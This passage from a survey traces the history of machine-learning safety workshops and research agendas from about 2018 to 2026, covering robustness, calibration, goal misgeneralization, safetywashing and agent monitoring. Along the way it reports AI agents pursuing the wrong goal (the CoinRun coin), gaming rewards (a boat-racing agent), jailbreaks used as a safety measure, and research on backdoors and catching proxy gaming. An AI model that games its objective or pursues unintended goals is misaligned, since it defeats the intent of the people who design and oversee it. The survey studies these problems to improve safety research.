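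The label was also accurate, because the agent failed on data unlike its training data, which UDL's organisers had asked about for three years. In their 2021 call, ICML's organisers also wanted learning to move towards "the underlying causal mechanisms". The poster fitted that topic well, because the coin causes the reward and running right is only correlated with it. Researchers on distribution shift already recommended training in varied environments, and moving the coin in a few levels is a simple way to do that.

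The term "robustness" mainly obscured the agent's competence. It suggests a system that has stopped working, but this agent was still acting skillfully, which made the failure worrying. The problem also didn't fit neatly into either of two of SafeML's three areas, specification and robustness. It resembled a specification failure because the agent did something nobody wanted. But an agent that games its reward scores highly, whereas this one scored badly on a correct reward, so a designer would not have found the problem by inspecting the reward.

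With the new name, the title referred to the problem of agents pursuing the wrong goal. The revised abstract called this a type of "generalization failure" instead of a type of "robustness failure", but explained it in much the same way. The poster's abstract had already stated that such agents use their abilities to pursue the wrong objective, so its readers learned the main point. Someone who only scanned the titles might have thought the poster was another paper on noisy inputs.

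"Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents", at the ICLR security workshop in 2021, is harder to describe as robustness research. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which came out later that year and was probably a continuation, gives a better idea of the subject. It labelled the morality of actions in 25 text adventure games, then used a language model with some knowledge of ethics to steer an agent away from immoral acts without hurting the agent's performance in the games.

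Such an agent may behave immorally because the game rewards it for doing so, even though nobody is attacking it and its data may be familiar. The paper still fit the workshop's definition of safety, since "don't steal" is a constraint.

### Would companies have done this work anyway?

Some researchers thought the emphasis on robustness was a mistake. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction. Krueger had spoken at SafeML and was later an author of the CoinRun paper. They introduced the concept of "prepotence" instead of asking when AI would match human intelligence. In Critch's summary, a prepotent system would transform the world and be impossible or very difficult for people to turn off, even if they worked together. Such a system could be dangerous even if it were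 less capable than a human in many ways.

Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions and warned that none was guaranteed to help. That November, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing areas, each out of 10, and called the scores "entirely subjective". "Neglect" means how little attention an area gets relative to its importance, and the 2030 column is a forecast.

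| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RL with several agents | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
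| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

UDL's central subject therefore got the joint lowest score for helpfulness. Preference learning got the same score, although Krakovna had counted value alignment as long-term work at SafeML. Interpretability and fairness, which she had counted as near-term, scored 8 and 6. If Critch was right, SafeML's organisers were justified in mixing near-term and long-term research, but several near-term topics mattered more for the long term than value alignment did.

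Critch's main reason was that companies need robust systems before they can sell them, so they will pay for robustness research themselves, and progress will mostly let them release AI sooner. Critch also thought that researchers in this area seldom reflected on how society works and so overlooked the consequences of what they were helping to build. One exception was Thomas Dietterich, an organiser of every UDL workshop, who had tried to interest the field in how human institutions stay reliable. Critch noted that Dietterich's paper on this had only eight citations.

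Paul Christiano, who had spoken at the 2017 alignment workshop, disputed the commercial argument in a comment on Critch's post. Critch's view was that if a company releases a product as soon as its reliability reaches, say, 8 out of 10, better research brings the release forward but doesn't make the product more reliable when it comes out. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a company wants reliability and speed to add up to 15, it might release a product scoring 6 for reliability and 9 for speed. After some progress on reliability, it might instead release one scoring 8 and 7, which is safer.

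Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. Later events seem to support Christiano's view, since companies released language models that made up facts, and people used them because they were good at other things. Critch could still answer that the required level of reliability was low.

Critch's own reasoning also gives robustness a larger role than its score suggests. Critch calculated that if people use an AI system a million times and any use could cause a disaster, then to be 55% sure of avoiding disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that each use is safe. This treats the uses as independent, so the overall probability is 0.9999994 to the millionth power, or about 0.55. Engineers may have checked the system in a thousand controlled trials, but Critch acknowledged that whether it will still be safe when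 conditions change is a question about out-of-distribution robustness. Christiano replied that answering such questions was basically the goal of the field.

Another defence was based on regulation. Critch believed that computer scientists could help most by anticipating what governments and the public would demand of AI and showing that companies could deliver it. A company finds it harder to call a rule impossible once somebody has published a method for following it. Rohin Shah, a SafeML reviewer, commented that most such demands would be for AI systems to have some property, such as fairness. Engineers would have to train a system to have the property and then make sure the property held in every situation, which is a robustness problem. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for demands such as that language systems almost never trick people into thinking they are human.

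Shah's argument seems strong, but it supports robustness research only in combination with work on specifying the desired property. The CoinRun agent shows that robustness can fail even when the property has been specified well.

### Accidents that better models would not have prevented

Raji and Dobbe (2024) made almost the opposite complaint in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, that safety researchers had paid too little attention to the harm AI systems were already doing. The workshop paper went online in 2024, but its references stop around 2020, so it probably dates from the years of these workshops. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases.

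The examples chosen for safe exploration were two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing away from a crosswalk after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator who was supposed to be supervising the car was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because the system couldn't distinguish its white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time. Investigators found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive was ineffective.

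In both cases a safety mechanism existed and people didn't use it properly. A mathematical guarantee that a person can interrupt an agent doesn't help if the person isn't watching. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study how people and organisations behave around a system as well as the system itself.

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private viewing records. People at the company had decided to use the records, unlike in the example of an agent that knocks over a vase while pursuing its goal. The company gained from better recommendations while subscribers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe also listed harms that occur before a model makes any prediction, such as low pay for the workers who label disturbing images and the use of millions of faces to train facial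 recognition.

For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe described a cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, regulators approved a very effective new drug for tumours with a certain mutation after results in 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. IBM had more success in genomics, where the data is plentiful and consistent. Raji and Dobbe suggested that some tasks are unsuitable for machine learning.

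These cases show that the workshops' vocabulary leaves out important causes of harm, but they don't show that robustness is unimportant. Distribution shift is one of two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Yet both crashes began when a vision system misread an unusual scene, and a better system might have saved two lives even if nobody was paying attention. Their claim that investigators hardly ever blame a technical malfunction also rests on a few cases they selected. A proper estimate would need a large sample of accidents, chosen without regard to cause.

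Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, later made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report.

Critch worried about extinction and Raji and Dobbe about existing products, but they wanted some of the same things. All three thought technical researchers ignored institutions, and Critch gave accountability one of the two highest scores. Few papers at the eight main workshops dealt with accountability. Clark and Hadfield's proposal for private regulators was an exception.

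Researchers with such interests could attend other workshops. ICLR's *Responsible AI (RAI)* workshop in 2021, at the same conference as the security workshop, covered decisions about jobs, loans, policing and health care. Its organisers invited speakers with backgrounds in social work as well as machine learning, and they listed safety and robustness among their ideals. The conference as a whole therefore left out less than any single workshop did, but someone who designed a defence against altered images could still spend the day without meeting anyone who knew how people come to harm.

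### The case for starting with familiar problems

The organisers' best defence is that they had to start with subjects that machine learning researchers would take seriously. A newcomer can measure calibration in an afternoon and see whether a new method improves it, which nobody could do with the risk of human extinction.

Hendrycks, an organiser of all three UDLs, later described this kind of choice openly in a post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series. He and three colleagues had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covered largely the same research areas, but presented the work as a way to reduce that risk.

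It is difficult to say how many researchers this approach recruited. To find out, somebody would have to follow the people who published at UDL, count how many moved to problems of advanced AI after 2021, and compare them with similar researchers who never attended.

The evidence on whether the methods carry over is better, but mixed. Varied training, a standard remedy for distribution shift, also made agents in CoinRun less likely to pursue the wrong goal. But several of the methods at SafeML had failed when researchers tried them on a slightly harder toy problem.

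### Which safety tests measure more than ability?

If a safety score rises whenever models get better in general, companies will improve it without special effort. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested which safety scores rise this way. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most:

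$$\text{ability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *B*_ij is the rescaled result of model *i* on test *j*, and *v*_j is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Among the examples listed, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by each safety score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the order is identical, −100% if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For image classifiers, they measured ability by accuracy on ImageNet. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they called anything below 40% low. In the table, a positive number means more able models also did better on safety.

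| Safety measure | Type of model | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Language | 95.5% |
| Brier score | Image | 98.5% |
| Calibration error | Language | 20.1% |
| Calibration error | Image | 15.2% |
| ImageNet-A, natural photographs that are hard to classify | Image | 97.9% |
| Small changes found by following the gradient | Image | −41.8% |
| ANLI, sentences that people wrote to fool older models | Language | 81.5% |
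| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) written by people | Language | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks found by following the gradient | Language | −28.4% |

The two measures of calibration gave very different results because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. It is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "refinement" term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A second model is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is much better because it is lower, at 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.06.

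Ren and colleagues still considered the Brier score reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy. The good Brier scores that ffrench-Constant and colleagues found for recent language models therefore partly reflect how many questions the models got right.

The robustness results support Critch on one point. Ordinary progress was already making image classifiers more robust to difficult natural photographs. Classifiers that did better on ordinary photographs almost always did better on the difficult ones too, much as Taori and colleagues had found. But among the 63 adversarially trained classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust to deliberate attacks. General progress would not have solved that problem, so by this measure adversarial examples were one of SafeML's better choices of topic, although their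 dominance of the programme had looked like a weakness.

Similar results for image and language models also suggest that some of the workshops' measures carried over to newer systems. Calibration error had little to do with ability in either, and gradient-based attacks behaved similarly in both.

Alignment research fared no better than robustness research. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with ability. Overall, around half of the safety tests mostly tracked ability. Ren and colleagues blamed this on researchers choosing problems by verbal argument, and called some of those arguments "dubious", including the distinction between ordinary misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization.

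That seems unfair to Langosco and colleagues, who measured the distinction in their CoinRun experiment. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck and how often it ran past the coin to the end of the level, and either number could change without the other. This is close to what Ren and colleagues were asking for. The criticism from Ren and colleagues applies better to writers who used the distinction without measuring anything.

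Their method also has limits. They left out anomaly detection, which covers much of UDL's work on OOD inputs, because it had no well-established benchmark. They used models from 2024 and earlier, and suspected that tests such as ANLI had measured something distinct in older models, so a topic that looked like a separate safety problem in 2019 may have been one at the time. They also acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't make a test useful. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that real attackers don't restrict themselves to tiny changes still applies to the gradient attack in the table.

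A high correlation doesn't make a problem unimportant. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to leave such problems to general progress. This is good advice if companies wait for that progress before they release a system. If they don't, people will use the unreliable version in the meantime, and research that makes it reliable sooner could prevent accidents.

### Three explanations for a narrow programme

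The papers at these workshops covered fewer subjects than the organisers usually asked for. The wording of the call for papers may have put some authors off, few people may have been writing on the missing subjects, or reviewers may have preferred familiar work and rejected the rest.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Submissions change when organisers add or drop a topic | A new topic attracts no more papers than before |
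| The supply of papers | Submissions match what researchers were publishing elsewhere at the time | Many papers on a missing subject existed, but their authors did not submit them |
| Reviewers' taste | Papers on unusual subjects are rejected more often than others of similar quality | Acceptance rates are the same for all subjects |

SafeML is the only one of the eight workshops for which an organiser published figures on submissions by subject. Adversarial examples were as dominant among the near-term submissions as among the near-term papers accepted, so reviewers can't have caused that dominance. The call for papers did not name the subject either, which suggests that the dominance reflected what researchers were already working on.

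History makes the same explanation plausible. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes how work on existential risk from AI moved in the 2000s from speculation to formal reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian methods. AI research as a whole was then starting to model systems as rational agents. If safety researchers borrow the wider field's tools, it makes sense that they wrote about classifiers and benchmarks after deep learning became dominant.

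There is some evidence that calls for papers matter too. The call for the 2021 control workshop listed undesirable behaviour as one of seven topics, and about three of the workshop's 28 papers dealt with it, close to the four that an equal division would give. The call for the 2019 decision-making workshop had no such topic. If a similar share of that workshop's papers dealt with undesirable behaviour, the new topic made little difference. But an increase from 2019 to 2021 would not prove that the call was responsible, because interest in the subject may also have grown.

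Evidence about reviewers' taste is the weakest, because their decisions are rarely public. UDL accepted "Objective Robustness" although objectives were not among the topics in its call for papers, which suggests that its reviewers were open to unusual work. "Moral Scenarios" is a less convincing example, because two of its five authors, Bo Li and Dawn Song, helped organise the workshop that accepted it. Reviewers can also favour a paper for the wrong reasons. Ren and colleagues argued that work by well-known safety researchers often counts as safety research by association, when the same work by other researchers would count as an ordinary paper on capabilities.

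Full lists of submissions, with topics and review scores, would help to show whether a topic was rare because reviewers preferred others or because few people submitted papers on it. Even then, the numbers may be too small to tell. If a workshop accepts half of its submissions and receives only two papers on side effects, a fair committee will reject both a quarter of the time. Researchers would have to combine data from several workshops or ask two committees to review the same papers independently.

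Rejected papers also can't show what authors decided not to write, or how they changed a paper to suit its readers. Langosco and colleagues presented an alignment problem as one of robustness, while Hendrycks and colleagues left out most of the discussion of existential risk from a paper for academics. In a count of topics, both choices would look like a shortage of papers on advanced AI, although the authors made them with readers' tastes in mind. Interviews could help, especially with people who had suitable work but sent it elsewhere.

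Measuring supply would require a count of relevant papers that doesn't depend on any workshop. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review, a survey based on fixed search rules rather than on papers its authors already knew. It cites *Concrete Problems* and Raji and Dobbe's reply, alongside research on aviation and hospital safety. A similar search limited to 2018–2021 could show how many papers on side effects or wrong objectives the workshops might have received. The result would depend heavily on the search terms, since a search for "safe" or "safety" would have missed even UDL's own calls in 2019 and 2020.

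## What replaced these workshops, and what carried over?

Two of the invited speakers at UDL in 2021 thought that research on robustness and uncertainty paid too little attention to scale. Alec Radford, who had helped build the large image model CLIP at OpenAI, spoke about that model. The abstract of the talk, *Some Thoughts on Generalization, Robustness, and their application with CLIP* (Radford, 2021), called generalising to OOD inputs "a very difficult problem" and suggested trying to avoid it. A model trained on enough varied data will have seen something relevant to many inputs that would be OOD for a model trained on a standard dataset.

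CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. To use it as a classifier, someone lists the possible class names, and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on.

### When the training data is the web

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested CLIP on seven of the natural distribution shifts that Taori and colleagues used. A typical ImageNet classifier made five times as many mistakes on these as on the standard ImageNet test. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed this gap in accuracy by up to 75%, far more than the robustness methods Taori and colleagues tried.

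The researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on the standard test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted data fell slightly, including a drop of 4.7 points on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. The only large gain on shifted data was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's procedure. The extra training had mostly taught the model things specific to ImageNet.

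These results made distribution shift harder to define. For a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, a set of sketches is clearly a shift. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, and its web training data probably included many sketches, so the "standard" test was no closer to that data than the "shifted" one. If CLIP does well on sketches, it may be good at handling unfamiliar images, or it may have trained on similar sketches. The same problem affects UDL's standing example of a digit classifier shown a cat, because a model trained on the web has been trained on many images of both cats and digits.

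Later work supported Radford's emphasis on data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet images. The CLIP-style models were no more robust than the classifiers, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. So CLIP's advantage seems to come from the variety of its training images, not from learning through captions.

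The advantage was also limited to certain kinds of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models, except under natural shifts. A month before the workshop, OATML's *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (2021) had warned that learning from web captions is powerful but can be dangerous.

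Pre-training on large datasets also helped models detect OOD inputs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a UDL poster, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They tested whether the networks could tell CIFAR-100 pictures from those of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes. They raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96%, and to 98.7% when the networks had one example picture from each unfamiliar class. This is partly an example of Radford's dodge, since ImageNet-21k presumably contains most of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

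Fort and colleagues also tried giving CLIP only the names of the unfamiliar classes. In UDL's example, that would mean adding "cat" to the ten digits as a possible answer. A digit classifier cannot answer "none of these", and this method gets around that only if someone knows beforehand which unfamiliar classes to name.

### Ten small networks or one large one?

In *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B* (the numbers are parameter counts), Dustin Tran criticized unfair comparisons. Researchers often showed that an ensemble of ten networks gave better uncertainty estimates than one of the ten, although the ensemble used ten times as much computation. Tran thought that much or all of the advantage would disappear if they compared the ensemble with a single network ten times as large, and that methods should therefore be compared using equal computation.

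Some ensembles are much cheaper. Tran described BatchEnsemble, in which the networks share one matrix of weights, *W*, and each network *k* adjusts it with two short vectors of its own:

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^{\top})$$

The circle means each entry of *W* is multiplied by the matching entry of the matrix made from *r* and *s*. If *W* is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, ten separate networks need 10 million weights for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights and 2,000 more per network, or 1.02 million in all.

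Tran also presented results on large models, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports in detail. Recent designs were better calibrated than the literature had suggested, and more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Within a model family, larger models were somewhat worse calibrated on familiar data but better calibrated under distribution shift. An engineer might therefore improve calibration as much by choosing a newer or larger network as by adding a special method.

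*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures and are often better calibrated on difficult ones. Suppose a model reports 75% confidence on average on familiar pictures and is right 85% of the time. On harder pictures, its accuracy drops to 65%, while its confidence drops only to 66%. Its calibration error almost disappears, but only because its confidence fell less than its accuracy, which cancelled its earlier underconfidence. Even harder pictures could make it overconfident.

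### Four headings for ML safety

Radford's approach depends on the data containing something relevant. Two months after the workshop, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argued that the data often would not. Driving systems trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in rare situations. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign on a shirt, on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer.

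Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the new paper partly revised its list of problems. It defined ML safety as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, emphasizing "long-term and long-tail risks". Hendrycks and colleagues looked for problems that would become harder during the 2020s or that more capable models would make worse.

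They gave several reasons for starting early. One was an estimate, in a report for the US Department of Defense, that engineers make about 75% of a system's most safety-critical decisions early in its development. They also doubted that competition would produce safe systems, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

The paper has four headings:

- **Robustness** covers rare, extreme events and deliberate attacks. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted tests with events of that kind, and attacks that go beyond tiny changes to pixels. They also included "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that books a flight perfectly well to the wrong city. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had made the same sort of error.
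- **Monitoring** covers anomaly detection, calibration, honest outputs, backdoors and unexpected capabilities. Operators need to know when to override a model, and too many false alarms would teach them to ignore warnings. Designers may not know what a large model can do. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic without anyone setting out to teach it.
- **Alignment** is about objectives that are hard to specify, hard to optimise, easy to game or harmful in ways that nobody intended. An agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
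- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to make a system's surroundings safer, through better cybersecurity and better forecasts for political leaders. Nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings still nearly led to catastrophe.

The table compares these problems with UDL's 2021 topics and with the scheme that Krakovna and the other SafeML organisers had used in 2019.

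| Problem in the 2021 paper | UDL in 2021 | SafeML in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Distribution shift | Robustness: adaptation, worst cases | Kept, with more extreme tests |
| Attacks | Adversarial shifts | Robustness: worst cases, verification | Kept, with a wider range of attacks |
| Anomaly detection | Anomaly and OOD detection | Assurance: monitoring | Kept, and extended to misuse |
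| Calibration | Calibration | None | Kept from UDL |
| Honest outputs | None | None | Added |
| Backdoors | None | None | Added |
| Unexpected capabilities | None | Partly interpretability | Added |
| Value learning | None | Specification: preference learning | Renamed |
| Turning values into action | None | None | Added |
| Proxy gaming | None | Specification: reward hacking | Renamed |
| Clarifying values | None | None | Added |
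| Unintended consequences | None | Specification: side effects | Renamed and widened |
| Cybersecurity | None | None | Added |
| Forecasting and decisions | None | None | Added |

Half of the fourteen problems were new to both schemes, though the workshops had already covered some of them. The ICLR security workshop, for example, had accepted papers on backdoors that May. Hendrycks and colleagues kept all four of UDL's contributions but divided them between two headings. They put distribution shift and attacks under robustness. Anomaly detection and calibration went under monitoring, because they treated these mainly as tools for the people who supervise a model.

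Some topics were dropped or given less prominence. Hendrycks and colleagues supported research on fairness and privacy but left both to other agendas, whereas SafeML's organisers had deliberately included them. Safe exploration has no entry of its own, although they recommended teaching agents to obey constraints and act cautiously. Bayesian networks, a popular subject at UDL, are also missing, probably because they are a method and the paper sorts research by problem.

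The paper also connects attacks and alignment more closely than either scheme does. Like SafeML's panellists, Hendrycks and colleagues compared reward gaming to an attack on a model, and they concluded from this that researchers should regularly attack learned reward functions to find their loopholes.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) belongs to a series for policymakers that still uses the older scheme of sorting safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification.

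### The ML Safety Workshop of 2022

The four headings became the programme of a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022. Its organisers wrote in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) that, to their knowledge, it was the first at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks" (existential risks). The claim is plausible if "emphasize" is read strictly, because long-term safety had been a small part of SafeML's programme in 2019, and SafeML's call did not ask authors to discuss human extinction.

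The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, nearly five times the combined total of the four Open Philanthropy workshop grants described earlier. Half was for the best papers, and half was for good explanations of how a paper's work related to existential risk, which had to engage with existing arguments. An author could therefore compete for the second half by adding such an explanation to an ordinary paper on anomaly detection. Hendrycks had kept most discussion of existential risk out of the 2021 paper, a year before this workshop offered prizes for it.

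Most of the technical topics, including robustness to attackers and anomaly detection, came from the earlier workshops. The organisers now recommended anomaly detection for catching proxy gaming. They listed interpretability under monitoring, hoping it would help people understand the goals of advanced systems. They also added cooperative AI, research on how AI systems and people can work together, to systemic safety. Corrigibility, which SafeAI's organisers had listed in 2019, appeared under alignment.

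Some people from the earlier workshops also returned. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li of UDL, Bo Li of the 2021 security workshop and Dorsa Sadigh as speakers.

### Where the older series went

UDL seems to have ended in 2021. ICML's 2022 workshop programme split its subjects among several more specialised workshops and also covered parts of safe decision-making. Many of these workshops had an organiser who had taken part in the earlier ones.

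| Workshop at ICML in July 2022 | Subject | Organiser with a link to the earlier workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious Correlations, Invariance, and Stability | Models that rely on misleading features | Uri Shalit, UDL panellist in 2021 |
| Shift Happens | Test data beyond ImageNet | Matthias Hein, co-author of AutoAttack |
| Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification | Conformal prediction and related methods | Sharon Li, UDL organiser |
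| Human-Machine Collaboration and Teaming | When a model should defer to a person | Adrian Weller, SafeML organiser |
| Safe Learning for Autonomous Driving | Vehicles that must meet safety specifications | Sylvia Herbert, organiser of the 2021 control workshop |

At another of these workshops, Principles of Distribution Shift, the organisers complained that "distribution shift" had a "multitude of possible meanings". They wanted to know which shifts happen in practice and which ones a model can be expected to handle. The First Workshop on Pre-training covered large models, and its organisers included Chelsea Finn, another UDL panellist. ICML held both workshops and the one on distribution-free methods on 23 July, so former UDL regulars had to choose between them.

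UDL may have become too broad. It had more than 100 posters in 2021, and the organisers of the workshop on spurious correlations counted over 50 papers closely related to their topic at three recent conferences.

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does not list either of the two decision-making workshops under its old name. The chairs accepted 63 of 106 proposals and mentioned that many strong ones were about reinforcement learning, so a successor may have been rejected because of the competition, or nobody may have proposed one. Workshops on trustworthy embodied AI and trustworthy robotics covered related subjects. A safe RL workshop was also planned for the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its organisers mentioned research on changing an agent's environment, restricting its autonomy and letting people intervene (IJCAI,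 *Safe RL 2022*, 2022).

### From labels to agents

Some workshops are still devoted to UDL's main question, whether a model can indicate when it may be wrong. One of them, *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*, took place at ICLR in Singapore on 27 April 2025. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks, and a hallucination is an output that conflicts with the facts or with what the user wanted. The organisers, who again included Sharon Li, asked on their site, ICLR (2024), how to estimate uncertainty in language models with little computation and how to explain it to ordinary users. The invited speakers included Yisong Yue, an organiser of the 2019 decision-making workshop, and Jie Ren, a co-author of the 2021 poster on OOD detection.

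The next year's version, ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025), was about agents that book travel or manage work for people. Its organisers, who included Li for the second time, described reliability as a fundamental requirement for such systems. The workshop was scheduled for Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026, with a panel on whether people can trust agents with critical tasks.

A third workshop, ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (Seoul, 11 July 2026), was closer to statistics. The organisers invited papers on conformal prediction, calibration and abstention, which would all have suited UDL. Yarin Gal, a UDL panellist in 2021, spoke there. The organisers also asked for guarantees that cover a whole chain of models and tools, which single-image classifiers had never needed. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the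 chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

Monitoring an agent as it works raises a similar problem. A check that gives a false alarm 5% of the time is tolerable if someone runs it once, but if they run it after each of 20 steps, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The organisers therefore wanted tests that remain valid however often an operator looks at the results, so that the operator can act on them and stop the agent at any point.
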